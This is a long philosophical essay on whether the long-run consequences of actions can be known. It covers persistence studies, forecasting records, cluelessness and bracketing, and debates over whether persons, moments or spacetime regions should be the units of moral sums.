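Kelly (2019), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, gives a reason to doubt those figures. Neighbouring places resemble each other, so a hundred towns may provide far less information than a hundred unrelated cases. He imagines a map on which height stands for a town's income. The map has broad hills and valleys because rich towns are near other rich towns. A map of medieval heresy trials has its own hills and valleys, and some of them will line up with those on the first map by chance.

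Kelly tested this by scattering 200 points over a square and generating pairs of unrelated patterns. When similarity between points faded over about a third of the square's width, nearly half of the comparisons gave a $t$ statistic above 2, and the statistic had to exceed 5.5 to be significant at the usual 5% level. He then took the main result from each of 27 published studies and replaced one of its variables with artificial noise. Only about a quarter of the results held up. In *Understanding Persistence*, he adjusted 25 studies for broad geographical trends, such as the difference between northern and southern Italy, and the estimated effects typically fell by more than half.

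Conley and Kelly (2024) re-analysed 30 studies with a method that allows for both problems. Most of the original studies had reported results that would arise by chance about once in a thousand times or less. With the new method, two were significant at the 5% level and four in total at the 10% level. If none of the effects were real, we would expect one or two at the 5% level and three in total at the 10% level, so the whole set looks much like chance.

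The past may still have a lasting influence. The corrected estimates are so imprecise that they could miss a large effect, and Conley and Kelly conclude that "we just cannot tell". They also tested only one leading result from each study and stress that they were not trying to disprove any of them.

Even perfect persistence studies would not show what share of all past actions still matter, because economists choose cases where they suspect a lasting effect. The studies also trace effects in hindsight. A medieval observer could not have predicted how a pogrom would affect a twentieth-century election, and an effect that nobody could have foreseen would have given her no reason to act. Tarsney distinguishes the possibility that nothing we do makes a lasting difference from the possibility that some actions would but we cannot tell which. He finds the second much more plausible, because someone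 who knew the chances of every result of every action could surely find some way to improve the far future.

### What forecasters can show

Tests of forecasters bear more directly on what people can know in advance. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, analysed forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 for the following 5, 10 and 25 years. They chose slow-moving subjects, in which change is rare, to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of success. Specialists predicted the spread of nuclear weapons better than generalists did, but not changes to national borders.

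The experts estimated the probability that an event would happen at some point during the period, rather than on a particular date, so the test suits an evaluator who knows roughly what will happen but not when. Expert knowledge helped somewhat with these predictions, at least on nuclear weapons. But an evaluator who compares options needs to predict the effects of each one. It is harder to predict how a particular treaty will affect a country's pursuit of nuclear weapons than to predict that the country will acquire them.

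There is little other evidence on long-range forecasting. In earlier work by Tetlock, experts' accuracy fell towards chance about five years ahead, though Tarsney points out that it remained above chance. In *How feasible is long range forecasting*, a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser looked for the track record of forecasts of ten years or more and found it difficult to learn much from them. Forecasters had often been too vague for anyone to judge whether they were right, and they seldom said how confident they were. In other cases, nobody had kept measuring what they had predicted. Tarsney knows of no collection of forecasts for more than a century ahead.

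### How much evidence would be enough

If historians followed $n$ independent effects for $T$ years and found every one intact, they could rule out, with 95% confidence, any constant rate of nullifying events above $3/(nT)$, because at that rate the chance of seeing none is $e^{-3}$, or 5%. Suppose all 30 of Conley and Kelly's studies had found genuine effects that lasted 500 years, and that these were a fair sample of all past actions. The highest rate not ruled out would be 0.0002 a year, which is still above the 0.000135 at which Tarsney's grant beats the health programmes if people settle other stars. With 45 such effects, the limit would fall below 0.000135.

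If people stay in the Solar System, historians would need half a million effects, all intact after 500 years, which no archive will ever provide. Forecasting tests are even less useful at such low rates. The chance of a nullifying event within 25 years is 22% at a rate of 1 in 100 a year, 0.25% at 1 in 10,000, and 0.000025% at 1 in 100 million. A few dozen good questions could distinguish the first rate from the second, but distinguishing the second from the third would take more than a thousand.

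Both calculations also assume that the rate stays the same, which MacAskill disputes. For rates this low, an evaluator has to rely on what she knows about causes instead of records of how long effects have lasted. Biologists might learn how often intelligence evolves, and so how soon another species would replace us. Engineers might learn whether people can live around other stars, and whether a disaster in one settlement would spread to the rest. On Tarsney's figures, at a rate of one in a million a year, the grant is worth about a hundredth as much as the health programmes if people can't settle other stars, and 47 million times as much if they can.

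## Whether the sign of the total can be known

The longer an effect lasts, the more it matters whether the effect is good or bad. Suppose a pathogen escapes from a laboratory that Tarsney's grant pays for, and the research raises the risk of extinction by as much as he expected the grant to lower it. The grant then does 47 million units of harm instead of 47 million units of good. Summing over the region makes the dates of these effects irrelevant, but we still need to know whether they raise or lower the total.

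In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman used this ignorance to object to consequentialism, the view that only an action's consequences determine whether it is right. A tiny change can alter everything that follows, so nearly every action has effects for centuries, and we can foresee hardly any of them. Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, quotes an illustration from Greaves. A woman who stops to help an old lady across the road runs slightly late that evening and so delays other people by a few seconds. Some of them were about to conceive a child and now conceive a different one, so everything that child does is partly a result of the woman's kindness.

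### Effects that cancel and effects that do not

Greaves answered in 2016 that effects like these usually drop out of the expected total. Suppose one of the two possible children would make the world better than the other by an amount $v$. The woman has no more reason to think that helping leads to the better child than that walking on does. If she gives each possibility the same probability $p$, the effect contributes

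$$p v - p v = 0$$

to the difference between her options. The actual totals may differ enormously, but the expected totals differ only by the effects she can foresee. Greaves calls this *simple cluelessness*.

Friederich thinks requiring exact equality is too strict, since helping the old lady raises the chance of befriending her or falling in love with her son. He would call the case simple as long as the woman deciding whether to help has no reason to expect either option's unforeseen effects to be systematically and substantially better.

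In *complex cluelessness*, a decision-maker has reasons to expect the unforeseen effects of one option to be much better than those of another, reasons to expect the opposite, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other. Greaves's example is the effect of bed nets on population, about which there are serious arguments on both sides.

The seed store has effects of both kinds. Its builders will marry people they would not otherwise have met, and nobody has any idea whether that is good or bad. But we can explain how the store might cause harm by leading farmers to abandon their older varieties, and how it might prevent wars by making the food supply secure.

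Friederich traces the difference to how the effects come about. A light switch turns on a lamp in any weather and whatever mood people are in, so philosophers call this causation insensitive. The old lady's crossing leads to a particular child only if countless other details of that evening also turn out a certain way. An evaluator can seldom say anything about whether such a sensitive effect will help or harm, but she can often explain how an insensitive one might do either. However, simple cluelessness can also arise when causation is insensitive. In one of Friederich's cases, a traveller with a boat to catch comes to a fork with no signpost. Whether she catches it depends very reliably on which road she takes, but her cluelessness is still simple.

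### How far ahead the sign holds

When the unforeseen effects do not cancel, a larger region can make the sign harder to know. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that an action brings a known gain of 10 in the first century. In each later century, its side effects have an expected value somewhere between −3 and +4, and the official cannot narrow this range. If the value is −3 in one later century, it is −3 in all of them, and the same holds for +4.

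| Further centuries | Lowest expected total | Highest expected total | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | Positive |
| 1 | 7 | 14 | Positive |
| 2 | 4 | 18 | Positive |
| 3 | 1 | 22 | Positive |
| 4 | −2 | 26 | Indeterminate |
| 10 | −20 | 50 | Indeterminate |

The total is certain to be positive with three further centuries but not with four. In general, if the known gain is $G$ and the worst side effects subtract $b$ per century, the sign is certain only for fewer than $G/b$ further centuries.

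This conflicts with the earlier advice to use a large region. Suppose the gain of 10 will arrive in one of the first ten centuries, nobody knows which, and the side effects fall in the other nine. The official needs to include all ten centuries to be sure of counting the gain, but the total over ten centuries could be anywhere from −17 to 46. If the side effects cost at most 1 unit per century, the total would be at least 1, and she could ignore the date. So summing over a region solves her timing problem only if the worst possible side effects add up to less than the gain.

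A discount rate above about 0.26% a year would also make the total in the table positive, even over an endless future, though the official would know no more about the side effects than before. If the side effects themselves fade at that rate, the total is positive without discounting. Nullifying events make it harder for a longtermist to secure a lasting benefit, but here they would help the official by limiting the possible harm.

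The result also changes if the official has probabilities for the side effects and the errors are independent across centuries. Suppose each century's side effects are equally likely to take any value from −3 to +4. The average is 0.5 per century, so the expected total after $n$ further centuries is $10 + 0.5n$, which is positive for a region of any length. With four further centuries, the chance that the actual total is negative is about 1 in 3,600. That chance peaks at a little over 1% with around twenty further centuries and then falls, because the expected gain grows faster than the typical accumulated error.

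This result requires the official to know the average as well as requiring independence. If the average in each century could be anything from −3 to +4, her credal set would still include a distribution in which every century averages −3, and she would no longer know the sign of the total at the fourth further century, as before. Even if she could narrow the average to between −0.1 and +0.1, the sign would be certain for fewer than a hundred further centuries.

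### Why an evaluator may lack precise probabilities

If the official had a precise probability for every outcome, the expected total would be a single number with a sign. Complex cluelessness is a problem for the total only if she shouldn't have such probabilities.

In *Maximal Cluelessness*, Mogensen starts from the claim that the indirect effects of our actions are overwhelmingly important and inscrutable. He combines this with the maximality rule, which permits an option unless some alternative is better according to every probability function in the credal set. Together they seem to undermine many of the priority rankings that effective altruists have proposed. Mogensen concludes that we have no compelling decision theory that fits a long-term outlook and doesn't understate our uncertainty.

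DiGiovanni (2026) argues in *Cluelessness* that the problem with a precise figure is its arbitrariness. This is a reply to critics, who sometimes attribute the preference for credal sets to discomfort about naming a figure. A student halfway through a long sum is uncertain about a number that exists, but the official's evidence may not determine a number at all, in which case thinking for longer will not reveal one.

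DiGiovanni makes a broader argument from unawareness, meaning that we picture many possible consequences only vaguely and have never thought of others. His argument has three premises. First, to prefer one action to another on impartial grounds, we need some reason to expect that an idealised version of ourselves, able to work through every consequence, would give the preferred action the higher expected value. Second, if our understanding of the consequences is too coarse, we have no reason to expect this idealised version to favour either action or to rate them equally. Third, our understanding of the total consequences of any action is too coarse. He concludes that we are never justified in preferring one action to another for the sake of its total consequences.

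Effects nobody has thought of can matter enough to leave the sign of the total unknown. Suppose everything the official can think of puts the store's value at 10, but there is a one in five chance that something she has missed will determine the outcome instead. If the expected value in that case could be anywhere from $-V$ to $V$, the expected total is between $8 - 0.2V$ and $8 + 0.2V$, so she knows its sign only if $V$ is below 40. She might be willing to say that it is if the region covers a thousand years, but probably not if it covers the galaxy.

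One reply is that unknown effects are as likely to be good as bad, so she should set their average to zero and work with 8. DiGiovanni objects that this symmetry breaks as soon as she discovers something new. Suppose she learns that rats breed in seed stores and carry plague to nearby towns. She should now suspect that the store has other harms she has missed. But perhaps she found this harm only because she was looking harder for harms than for benefits. People also tend to notice the possibilities that interest them, so the effects on her list are not a fair sample of the ones she has missed. She therefore has evidence on both sides, as is characteristic of complex cluelessness.

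DiGiovanni doesn't extend his conclusion to everyday choices, where we understand the mechanisms well and have often succeeded in similar cases. He also doesn't say that nothing matters, since honesty and compassion still give people reasons to act. His argument depends most on its third premise, which is also the hardest to establish. As evidence, he notes that people trying to do the most good have often found considerations that reversed their earlier judgments. This is a good reason to distrust confident claims about the far future, but it doesn't show that no two actions can ever be compared.

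### Why plans for the far future backfire

Greaves responded to complex cluelessness by proposing that we choose actions aimed at the far future from the start, such as reducing the risk of extinction. Friederich argues that this does not avoid the problem and can make it worse. We can act only on the present, so to affect the far future we need a chain of reliable causes, and almost every link also affects other things.

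He takes research on solar geoengineering as an example. We should learn from the research whether the technique is feasible, policymakers should then see it as an option and plan for it, and aircraft might eventually release particles that reflect sunlight and cool the Earth. But politicians who expect a technical fix may do less to cut emissions, so the research could make the planet warmer. The particles would also change rainfall. Even a small trial might weaken the will to cut emissions, which makes the side effects hard to study in advance.

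Friederich gives other cases. A country that gives up some of its nuclear weapons may be less able to retaliate, which makes a first strike more tempting. Scientists who enhance a virus to prepare for pandemics may let it escape or teach others how to make a weapon. A company that races to build advanced AI before less careful rivals may make the danger arrive sooner. Just drawing attention to a neglected danger can give a malicious person the idea of causing it.

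He allows that far-future projects may still be worth pursuing if humanity is living through an unusually dangerous period or is about to fix its values for a very long time. He also says that such projects are "prone to backfiring", which his examples only partly support. They show that well-meant projects can do harm in ways we can describe in advance, but not how often this happens or how large the harm is compared with the benefit. For example, a disarmament treaty that slightly increases the temptation to strike first could still make nuclear war less likely overall. His examples do show that there are reasons for and against these projects, which is enough for complex cluelessness.

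Friederich is more hopeful about bed nets, because charities can study their side effects. The ecological collapse that some writers predicted from population growth has not happened, and life expectancy and child survival have since improved greatly. The charity evaluator GiveWell examined whether free nets make mosquitoes resistant to insecticide, damage local markets, cause unequal treatment or draw skilled workers away from more urgent jobs, and judged that none of these was likely to outweigh the benefits. The worry that a particular child will grow up to be a brutal military leader is a case of simple cluelessness. All this evidence covers decades at most, so it bears on the first rows of the table above but not on how a larger population today will affect people in 2700.

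### Lasting effects with an unknown sign

Longtermists' appeal to lasting states is a good answer to the worry that effects fade, or that nobody can say when they will occur. Greaves and colleagues compare these states to holes on a windy golf green, where the ball rolls unpredictably until it falls into one and stays there.

To know the sign, we also need to know which lasting state of the world is better, and whether our action makes that state more likely. Greaves and colleagues concede that when one of the states is extinction, which is better depends on our moral views. If bad lives count for more than good ones, or if most future lives will be bad, extinction might be less bad than survival.

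They suggest that anyone who holds such a view should work on other lasting states, for example by helping to give advanced AI the right values or by preventing permanent damage to the climate. This reply bears on the sign, because people who disagree about whether humanity should survive can agree that, if it does, its future should go well. But a project that affects AI or the climate is likely to affect the chance of survival too. Someone who can't tell whether survival is good then can't tell whether the project is good, unless she can show that its effect on survival is small.

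Their other suggestions are to pay for research on long-run effects or to save money until a good opportunity appears. Suppose a project will do either 10 units of good or 10 units of harm. If the official can find out which before she spends, she can decline a harmful project, so she gets 10 or 0 instead of 10 or −10. Waiting therefore helps her if research can reveal the sign and waiting has no large side effects. DiGiovanni doubts both conditions, because later people will also be guessing about distant effects and may use the money badly. Research seems easier to defend than saving because it addresses the official's ignorance of the sign, while saving only postpones her decision.

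Greaves and MacAskill respond to unawareness by arguing that an outcome we have not thought of is one more thing we are uncertain about, and that we trade off uncertain outcomes all the time. DiGiovanni answers that ordinary uncertainty concerns outcomes we can describe, and that nobody can put a precise value on an outcome she cannot describe. On imprecision, Greaves and MacAskill accept that our probabilities may be imprecise, but hold that no reasonable credal set is wide enough to overturn their case.

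The asteroid defence is a test case for this second claim. On the figures given earlier, it does more good than the same money spent on bed nets if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than one in 20 million. The estimated reduction is ten times that, or one in 2 million. But a system that can push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it. If the chance of extinction through misuse is higher than about one in 2.2 million, the nets do more good, even without counting the nets' long-run effects.

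To prefer the defence under every distribution in her set, the official therefore has to be sure that the chance of misuse is below one in 2.2 million. It is hard to see what evidence could make her sure of this when nobody has built the system. Greaves and MacAskill's claim is more plausible for projects that lower the risk by much more than they could raise it. For each such project, someone has to argue that the possible harm is that small compared with the benefit. A larger future population does not help the argument, because it multiplies the harm as well as the benefit.

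### Acting on a best guess

Other critics reject credal sets altogether. One argument is that a person has to choose something in the end, so she may as well settle on a probability. DiGiovanni replies that having to choose gives her no reason to favor one option over the other. This seems right, since a person forced to pick between two sealed boxes learns nothing about their contents by picking.

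The philosopher Adam Elga has a better argument for precise probabilities. Suppose an official's probability for some claim could be anything from 0.1 to 0.8. A first bet loses 10 units if the claim is true and wins 15 if it is false, and a second bet wins 15 if the claim is true and loses 10 if it is false. The first has an expected value between −5 and 12.5 and the second between −7.5 and 10, so she may refuse each of them. But accepting both would gain her 5 units whether or not the claim is true. Elga thinks that a rational person who knows both bets are coming would not refuse both, and that only precise probabilities explain why.

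A defender of credal sets can say that the official should compare whole plans, as Kollin and colleagues recommend for exchanges. Taking both bets beats refusing both under every distribution, so she should rule out at the start any plan to refuse both. DiGiovanni replies similarly to the objection that people with incomparable options can lose value through a series of exchanges. He says the objection depends on the assumption that we should evaluate each later choice without regard to the plan it belongs to, which he finds much less plausible than his own first premise.

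Some critics claim that precise guesses work better in practice. In *The Learning Trap*, dan.pandori (2026) tries to get past competing intuitions about this by simulating agents. But in any such test, the programmer must decide how often hidden consequences turn out well or badly, and the agents' scores depend on that decision. DiGiovanni makes a similar complaint that people who call precise guesses better already have a precise distribution of cases in mind.

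The writer Gregory Lewis argues that our judgments only need to be slightly better than chance, as experts' guesses about difficult political questions have been. This reply addresses the sign directly, and it would succeed if we had the evidence. But the forecasting record covers decades at most, and being right more often than not isn't enough. If the official is right 51% of the time, but each success does one unit of good and each mistake does two units of harm, her decisions do 0.47 units of net harm on average. DiGiovanni adds that there is also evidence that our judgments about the far future are biased, and that nobody knows how to weigh it against the weak evidence from forecasting.

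### The debate of August 2026

The EA Forum, a website for effective altruists, invited replies to DiGiovanni in its *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026). The competition drew 76 essays (Aldred and Tremlett 2026, *Results*). The judges were Mogensen, DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton, another co-author of the bracketing paper. They awarded prizes to three essays but withheld the largest prize because no essay had changed their minds significantly. Since all three judges had written in defence of the ideas under attack, their verdict is only weak evidence that the replies fail. One winning essay defended bottom-up bracketing, which gives up on knowing the total.

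In *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions*, Thornley (2026) accepts credal sets and finds that they still justify some comparisons. In the earlier choice between a seed store and a sea wall, either a blight or a flood is coming, and the official has no idea which is more likely.

| Option | If a blight comes | If a flood comes | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
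| Seed store | 10 | 0 | 0 to 10 |
| Sea wall | 0 | 10 | 0 to 10 |
| Small store and small wall | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Toss a coin between the store and the wall | 5 on average | 5 on average | 5 |

The official cannot rank the small projects against the store or the wall. But under every distribution, at least one of the store and the wall is worth 5 or more, so the small projects are never the best option. The coin toss is worth 5 whatever the probability of a blight, so it is better than the small projects under every distribution in the credal set. If real choices include options like these, DiGiovanni is wrong that no preference is ever justified.

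Clifton liked the argument but doubted it would settle much in practice. Thornley would have the official reject options that are never best and choose one that is uniquely best under some distribution. The store passes this test but is worth nothing under other distributions, and a real option that passed might be disastrous. Clifton would let other moral considerations override such weak support. He also questioned whether the official must prefer the coin toss. Once the coin lands, she has either the store or the wall, and she could not rank either above the small projects. Thornley's method can rule out some options but does not show whether the store or the wall is better.

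Another prizewinner, Magnus Vinding, argues that one option can be better than another to a degree, even when the credal set is divided. One of his suggested measures divides the difference between the midpoints of two options' ranges by half the sum of their widths. In the donation case with a range of 0.1 to 0.8, the nets' expected total runs from −60 to 45 and the wish's is 6. The midpoint for the nets is −7.5, so the measure gives −13.5/52.5, or about −0.26, a modest preference for the wish. Bracketing favours the nets in the same case.

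This gives the donor some guidance, but it depends on the ends of the range, which nobody can estimate. If the range were 0 to 0.7, the midpoint for the nets would be 7.5 and she would prefer them. In this example, Vinding's measure ranks the options as a single probability from the middle of the range would, so it brings back the arbitrary number that the credal set was meant to avoid. Clifton similarly objects that the boundaries are too vague for the measure to guide us. He also objects that adding the same background effects to both options can reverse the measure's ranking.

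Two other essays question how severe our unawareness is. Ben West (2026), in *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, models it as a shortage of time to think. In this model, the official knows the relevant facts but has not worked out everything that follows from them, so she can estimate how much she is likely to be missing and keep thinking until the chance of missing something is small. That may describe the store's effect on which crops farmers choose. It does not cover facts that nobody has discovered, and even a small chance of missing something can leave the sign unknown if the stakes are high enough.

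In *The Train to Arbitraryland* (2026), Jim Buhler starts with an easy choice about whether to press a button that is certain to cause a catastrophe. He then suggests adding the complications of real life one at a time, to find the point where a justified preference becomes arbitrary. The same procedure can be applied to the seed store. If a blight is certain and the store has no side effects, building it is clearly better. It is still better if farmers may abandon their old varieties, as long as the worst resulting losses are smaller than the lives saved. If side effects could cause a loss of 3 units a century against a gain of 10, the preference remains justified for three further centuries but not beyond them. DiGiovanni's third premise requires every real choice to lie past the point where preferences become arbitrary, and nobody has yet checked this case by case.

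## Persons or spacetime regions as the units of the sum

An evaluator who compares options only by their totals can divide up the future however she likes. In a finite world, every division gives the same total, as long as the value of a life is the sum of the values of its moments. Suppose Ann's life is worth 3 in one decade and 4 in the next, and Ben's is worth 5 and then 1. The total is 13 whether she adds up the two lives (7 + 6) or the two decades (8 + 5). The expected total under each probability distribution in her credal set doesn't depend on the division either.

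An evaluator who turns to bracketing because she cannot tell whether the total is positive or negative must first decide whether to count people, moments in people's lives, or regions of spacetime as the locations. She then asks at which of these locations she can compare the options, and the answer depends on which kind she chose.

### People who exist under only one option

People are the obvious units for the sum, since they are the ones who gain and lose. But even a small delay can change who is later born. If a donor buys bed nets instead of granting a wish, the two possible futures will have hardly anyone in common after enough generations. To compare the options for someone who exists in only one of those futures, the donor needs to know what not existing is worth to that person.

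One answer is that the question makes no sense. Kollin and colleagues cite the economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson, who call individual assessments of a prospect "meaningless if the person is not alive in all possible states". An evaluator who agrees has to leave such people out, which can remove effects that nobody is clueless about. Suppose a law will move egg production from cages to barns in three years. Few laying hens live that long, so the hens it affects have yet to hatch, and the disruption to the trade means that different eggs will hatch than would have without the law. Say a hen's life is worth −10 in a cage and −2 in a barn. No hen would live in both, so the law makes no hen better off, and an evaluator who leaves all these hens out counts no benefit from it.

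The other answer is that not existing is worth zero. Mogensen thinks people who do not exist can no more have a level of welfare than logic can have a temperature. Still, using zero gives the right result for the hens, because a thousand lives at −2 contain less total suffering than a thousand at −10. It works less well when the probabilities are vague.

In a new version of the donation case, with made-up figures, a woman called Xenia may live in a certain valley in 2700 if the donor buys nets, and a man called Yusuf may live there instead if the donor grants the wish. Either life would be worth 50, and the chance of each, given the donation that makes it possible, is anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8.

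| Location | Nets | Wish | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child at risk of malaria | 10 | 0 | Nets better |
| Child with a wish | 0 | 1 | Wish better |
| Xenia | 10 to 40 | 0 | Nets better |
| Yusuf | 0 | 10 to 40 | Wish better |
| The valley in 2700, whoever lives there | 10 to 40 | 10 to 40 | Indeterminate |

If the donor counts by person, she can compare the options for each of the four people, but this doesn't help her choose. The bottom-up rule drops only the locations she cannot compare, so it drops nobody, and the difference between the totals ranges from −21 to 39. The top-down rule uses the largest sets of people for which she can compare the totals, and two of these sets give opposite results. The nets are better by at least 19 for the children and Xenia together, while the wish is better by at least 1 for the children and Yusuf together. A real donation involves vast numbers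 of people like Xenia and Yusuf.

In a September 2025 post, Clifton argues that using spacetime regions as the units avoids this conflict. The valley in 2700 is the same location whether Xenia or Yusuf lives in it, and the donor has no idea which donation makes it better. The donor therefore sets the valley aside under either rule and compares only the effects on the two children, which favour the nets by 9 units. This changes how the effects are grouped but leaves the total exactly as uncertain as before.

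### What a valley is worth

Clifton concedes that regions don't seem to matter morally, which is a serious drawback. People may matter in themselves, or only as containers for experiences that matter, but nobody can wrong a region. He sees a trade-off between units that have a good moral rationale but give little guidance, and units that have a poor rationale but give intuitive answers. He is open to the idea that regions are the best we can do.

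This drawback is harmless in a plain sum, where all the value belongs to the experiences and regions are only a way to group them. It matters in bracketing because the choice of unit determines which experiences count. Xenia and Yusuf count if the donor considers them separately but not if she considers them together. Someone who cares about people needs a reason to consider them together, and living in the same valley does not seem to be one.

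Counting by region can also hide a benefit to a person whose identity is certain. Suppose a woman's life will be worth 12 units if she takes a cure and 10 if she doesn't. She will live in the north under one option and in the south under the other, but nobody knows which. If $p$ is the chance that the cure takes her north, the north gets $12p$ with the cure and $10(1-p)$ without it, and the south gets $12(1-p)$ and $10p$. Since $p$ could be anywhere from 0 to 1, her doctor can't compare the options in either region. A doctor who followed the bottom-up rule by region would therefore ignore her, and would withhold the cure if it cost anything. Under the top-down rule, the doctor adds north and south together and gives her the cure. A doctor who counted by person could compare 12 with 10 directly, without needing to know where she will live.

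### Which region is which

Kollin and colleagues use the same set of locations for every possible world. To use regions as the locations, an evaluator has to say which region in one world corresponds to which in another. That looks easy for the valley in 2700, because the valley and the calendar will be there whatever the donor does.

Matching regions between outcomes gets harder when an action moves the landmarks. The Earth travels about 30 kilometres a second, so if an action left it a minute behind in its orbit, it would be 1,800 kilometres from where it would otherwise have been. An evaluator who fixed her regions relative to the Sun would compare a city in one world with empty space in the other. She can avoid this by using places on Earth, but these can shift too. If a dam sent a river from the east valley to the west and the farmers followed it, the east valley in the world without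 the dam could be matched with the east valley in the world with it, because they are the same land, or with the west valley, because that is where the river would run.

How she matches the valleys affects the verdict. Suppose the farmers' lives will be worth between 10 and 40 units in total with the dam, and between 10 and 40 without it. If she matches the valleys by position, the west is clearly better with the dam and the east is clearly better without it, so she has the same conflict as with Xenia and Yusuf. If she matches them by the river, they count as one location, and she drops it because she can't compare the options there. Using regions therefore avoids the conflict between future people only if both options would put those people in the same place. If humanity spreads to other stars, and our choices affect which ones, there may be no such place.

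She could draw a larger region that includes both valleys. But then she needs to know how large a region should be.

### How large a unit should be

The size of the regions matters most when the timing is unknown, as when the town must choose between a reservoir and a levee without knowing which of two later centuries will be dry. The planner can't compare the projects in either century, so under the bottom-up rule the only difference she can count is a unit of fishing now, and she builds the reservoir. If she instead treats the two centuries as one location that lasts 200 years, the reservoir is worth 10 there and the levee is worth 20, whichever century is dry.

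| Later locations | What the bottom-up rule keeps | Reservoir | Levee | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate centuries | The present only | 1 | 0 | Reservoir |
| One period of 200 years | Everything | 11 | 20 | Levee |

The verdict reverses although nothing about the town, the weather or the planner's evidence has changed. It depends on the starting date of the periods as well as their length. If her 200-year periods began one century later, the dry and wet centuries would fall in separate periods, and she would again choose to build the reservoir.

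Very long units cause the opposite problem. Suppose the child at risk of malaria lives in the valley where Xenia or Yusuf may live in 2700, and the donor treats the valley from now until 2700 as a single location. The nets are worth 20 to 50 there and the wish 10 to 40, so she can't compare them and drops the location, which leaves only the child with a wish. Both rules now favor granting the wish, because she has put a life she could save today in the same unit as an effect she knows nothing about. Top-down bracketing always follows a determinate total, so it is less sensitive to the size of the unit than bottom-up bracketing, but the size can still change its result.

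Kollin and colleagues suggest a "sufficiently fine" partition of spacetime into regions but give no rule for how fine. An evaluator could match the unit to the problem, such as 200 years for the town, but then each choice would have its own units, and she could pick those that gave the answer she wanted. A human lifetime is a less arbitrary length, though it has no connection with droughts or blights.

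Only the smallest possible region and the whole future avoid an arbitrary choice of size. If the whole future is one region, bracketing is the same as summing and gives no verdict when the total is indeterminate. So whenever bracketing gives a verdict that summing does not, that verdict depends on how the future is divided.

### Very small regions and the far future

If the units are the smallest possible regions of spacetime, there is a simple argument for ignoring the far future altogether. Nobody can say whether building a seed store today will make any given cubic kilometre better or worse during any given hour in 2700, because nobody can trace how the store will affect who is there and how they feel. An evaluator who brackets should therefore set aside every such location in 2700.

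The argument goes from each location to all of them together, a step that fails for the reservoir and the levee. The step also fails for the seed store that attracts raiders, where the official can't compare the options in any single century even though the store is certain to raise the total.

Smaller units would not help her under the bottom-up rule, because the store might do good or harm in any of them. Using small regions therefore leads her to ignore the whole far future only if she follows the bottom-up rule or if the far-future effects are still indeterminate when she adds them up.

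The argument also applies to the near future. If the nets save a girl from malaria, nobody can say which room she will be in at noon on a given day next year, and her survival will change where other people are too. The donor therefore has no idea whether the nets make things better in any single room during any single minute. If the donor applied the bottom-up rule to regions this small, she would ignore the girl's life as well as effects in the year 2700. She can count the girl's life only by adding up the rooms and minutes it occupies, as the top-down rule allows, or by using persons as the units of the sum.

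### The person-centred defence of August 2026

Impartial Partially's prize-winning essay takes people as the units and defends the bottom-up rule by arguing that reasons to help come from individuals. The argument about what each person could object to also bears on the choice of units. The evaluator considers all of an option's effects on a person, early or late, before asking whether the option is better for that person, so she cannot choose the boundaries to suit her conclusion.

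Using persons as the units was a reply to DiGiovanni's earlier worry that a donor could reach opposite decisions by grouping effects differently. She could put the lives saved by bed nets in one group, call everything else unknown, and buy nets. She could also pick out a happy future that the nets make less likely by raising the risk of extinction, call everything else unknown, and refuse to buy them. If persons are the units, she can't do either, because she has to consider all of each person's prospects together.

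The essay leaves open what reasons we get from people who may never exist. In the discussion that followed, Impartial Partially suggested an answer that does not give non-existence a value of zero. Suppose an action saves Mel from malaria, which is worth 5 units, but may also bring Alice into existence with a life worth −10. If Alice exists, she can object to the action, whatever the value of not existing. If the probability that she will exist could be anywhere from 0 to 1, the two reasons add up to between −5 and 5, so either choice is permissible. If Alice's life might instead be happy or miserable and nobody can say which is more likely, she has no objection to either choice, so the decision depends on Mel's interests.

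But the far future may contain enormous numbers of people like Alice. In the judges' comments that Aldred and Tremlett published, DiGiovanni says that buying nets seems good for some far-future people and bad for others, and that we remain clueless about the balance. He doubts that the versions of bracketing with the best moral rationale will guide action. Impartial Partially replies that a theory should give no verdict when people's interests really conflict and nobody can weigh them. This reply defends the theory's truth, but the theory may then fail to recommend that a donor buy nets, as bracketing was meant to do.

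Mogensen raises a different problem in the same comments. If the three locations in the reservoir case are people, the levee would give 20 units to either the second or the third person. Mogensen suggests inventing the name Twiggy for whichever of them would receive the units.

| Person | Reservoir | Levee |
|---|---|---|
| The first person | 1 | 0 |
| Twiggy, who would get 20 with the levee | 0 | 20 |
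| The remaining person | 10 | 0 |

Twiggy is certain to be worse off with the reservoir. The planner can now compare the projects for all three people, and the bottom-up rule favours the levee by 20 to 11. The rule favoured the reservoir when she referred to the same people as "the second" and "the third".

A defender could say that Twiggy is only a description, and that complaints belong to actual individuals. This is plausible for people alive now, because we can point to them. But we can think about people who will be born in 2700 only through descriptions, such as "whoever farms this valley", and Mogensen's example shows that different descriptions of the same people can support different projects.

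### Moments and counterparts

DiGiovanni thinks that person-moments (people at particular times) are a more plausible source of reasons than whole people. One advantage is that they let an evaluator count small benefits. Suppose a pill would cure a woman's headache, and the relief is worth 1 unit. Taking the pill would also change how she spends the afternoon and whom she meets, so the rest of her life might go better or worse by up to 20 units. The pill's effect on her whole life is therefore between −19 and 21 units, and an evaluator who counted by person would have to set her aside. An evaluator who counted by moment could set aside only her later years and still count the benefit of relieving the headache.

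Using moments as the units doesn't help with the far future, though. Every moment of Xenia's life exists only if the donor buys nets, and every moment of Yusuf's only if the donor grants the wish. If a moment that never happens counts as zero, the donor still has the same two conflicting sets, with more members in each.

Another proposal is to pair each person who would exist under one option with a *counterpart* who would exist under the other, and to compare how the two would fare. Kollin and colleagues mention a version by the philosopher Christopher Meacham, which relates people across possible worlds by their role in moral reasoning. If Yusuf is Xenia's counterpart, the donor compares two identical ranges, each 10 to 40, finds the result indeterminate and drops the pair. She then buys nets, as she did when she counted by region.

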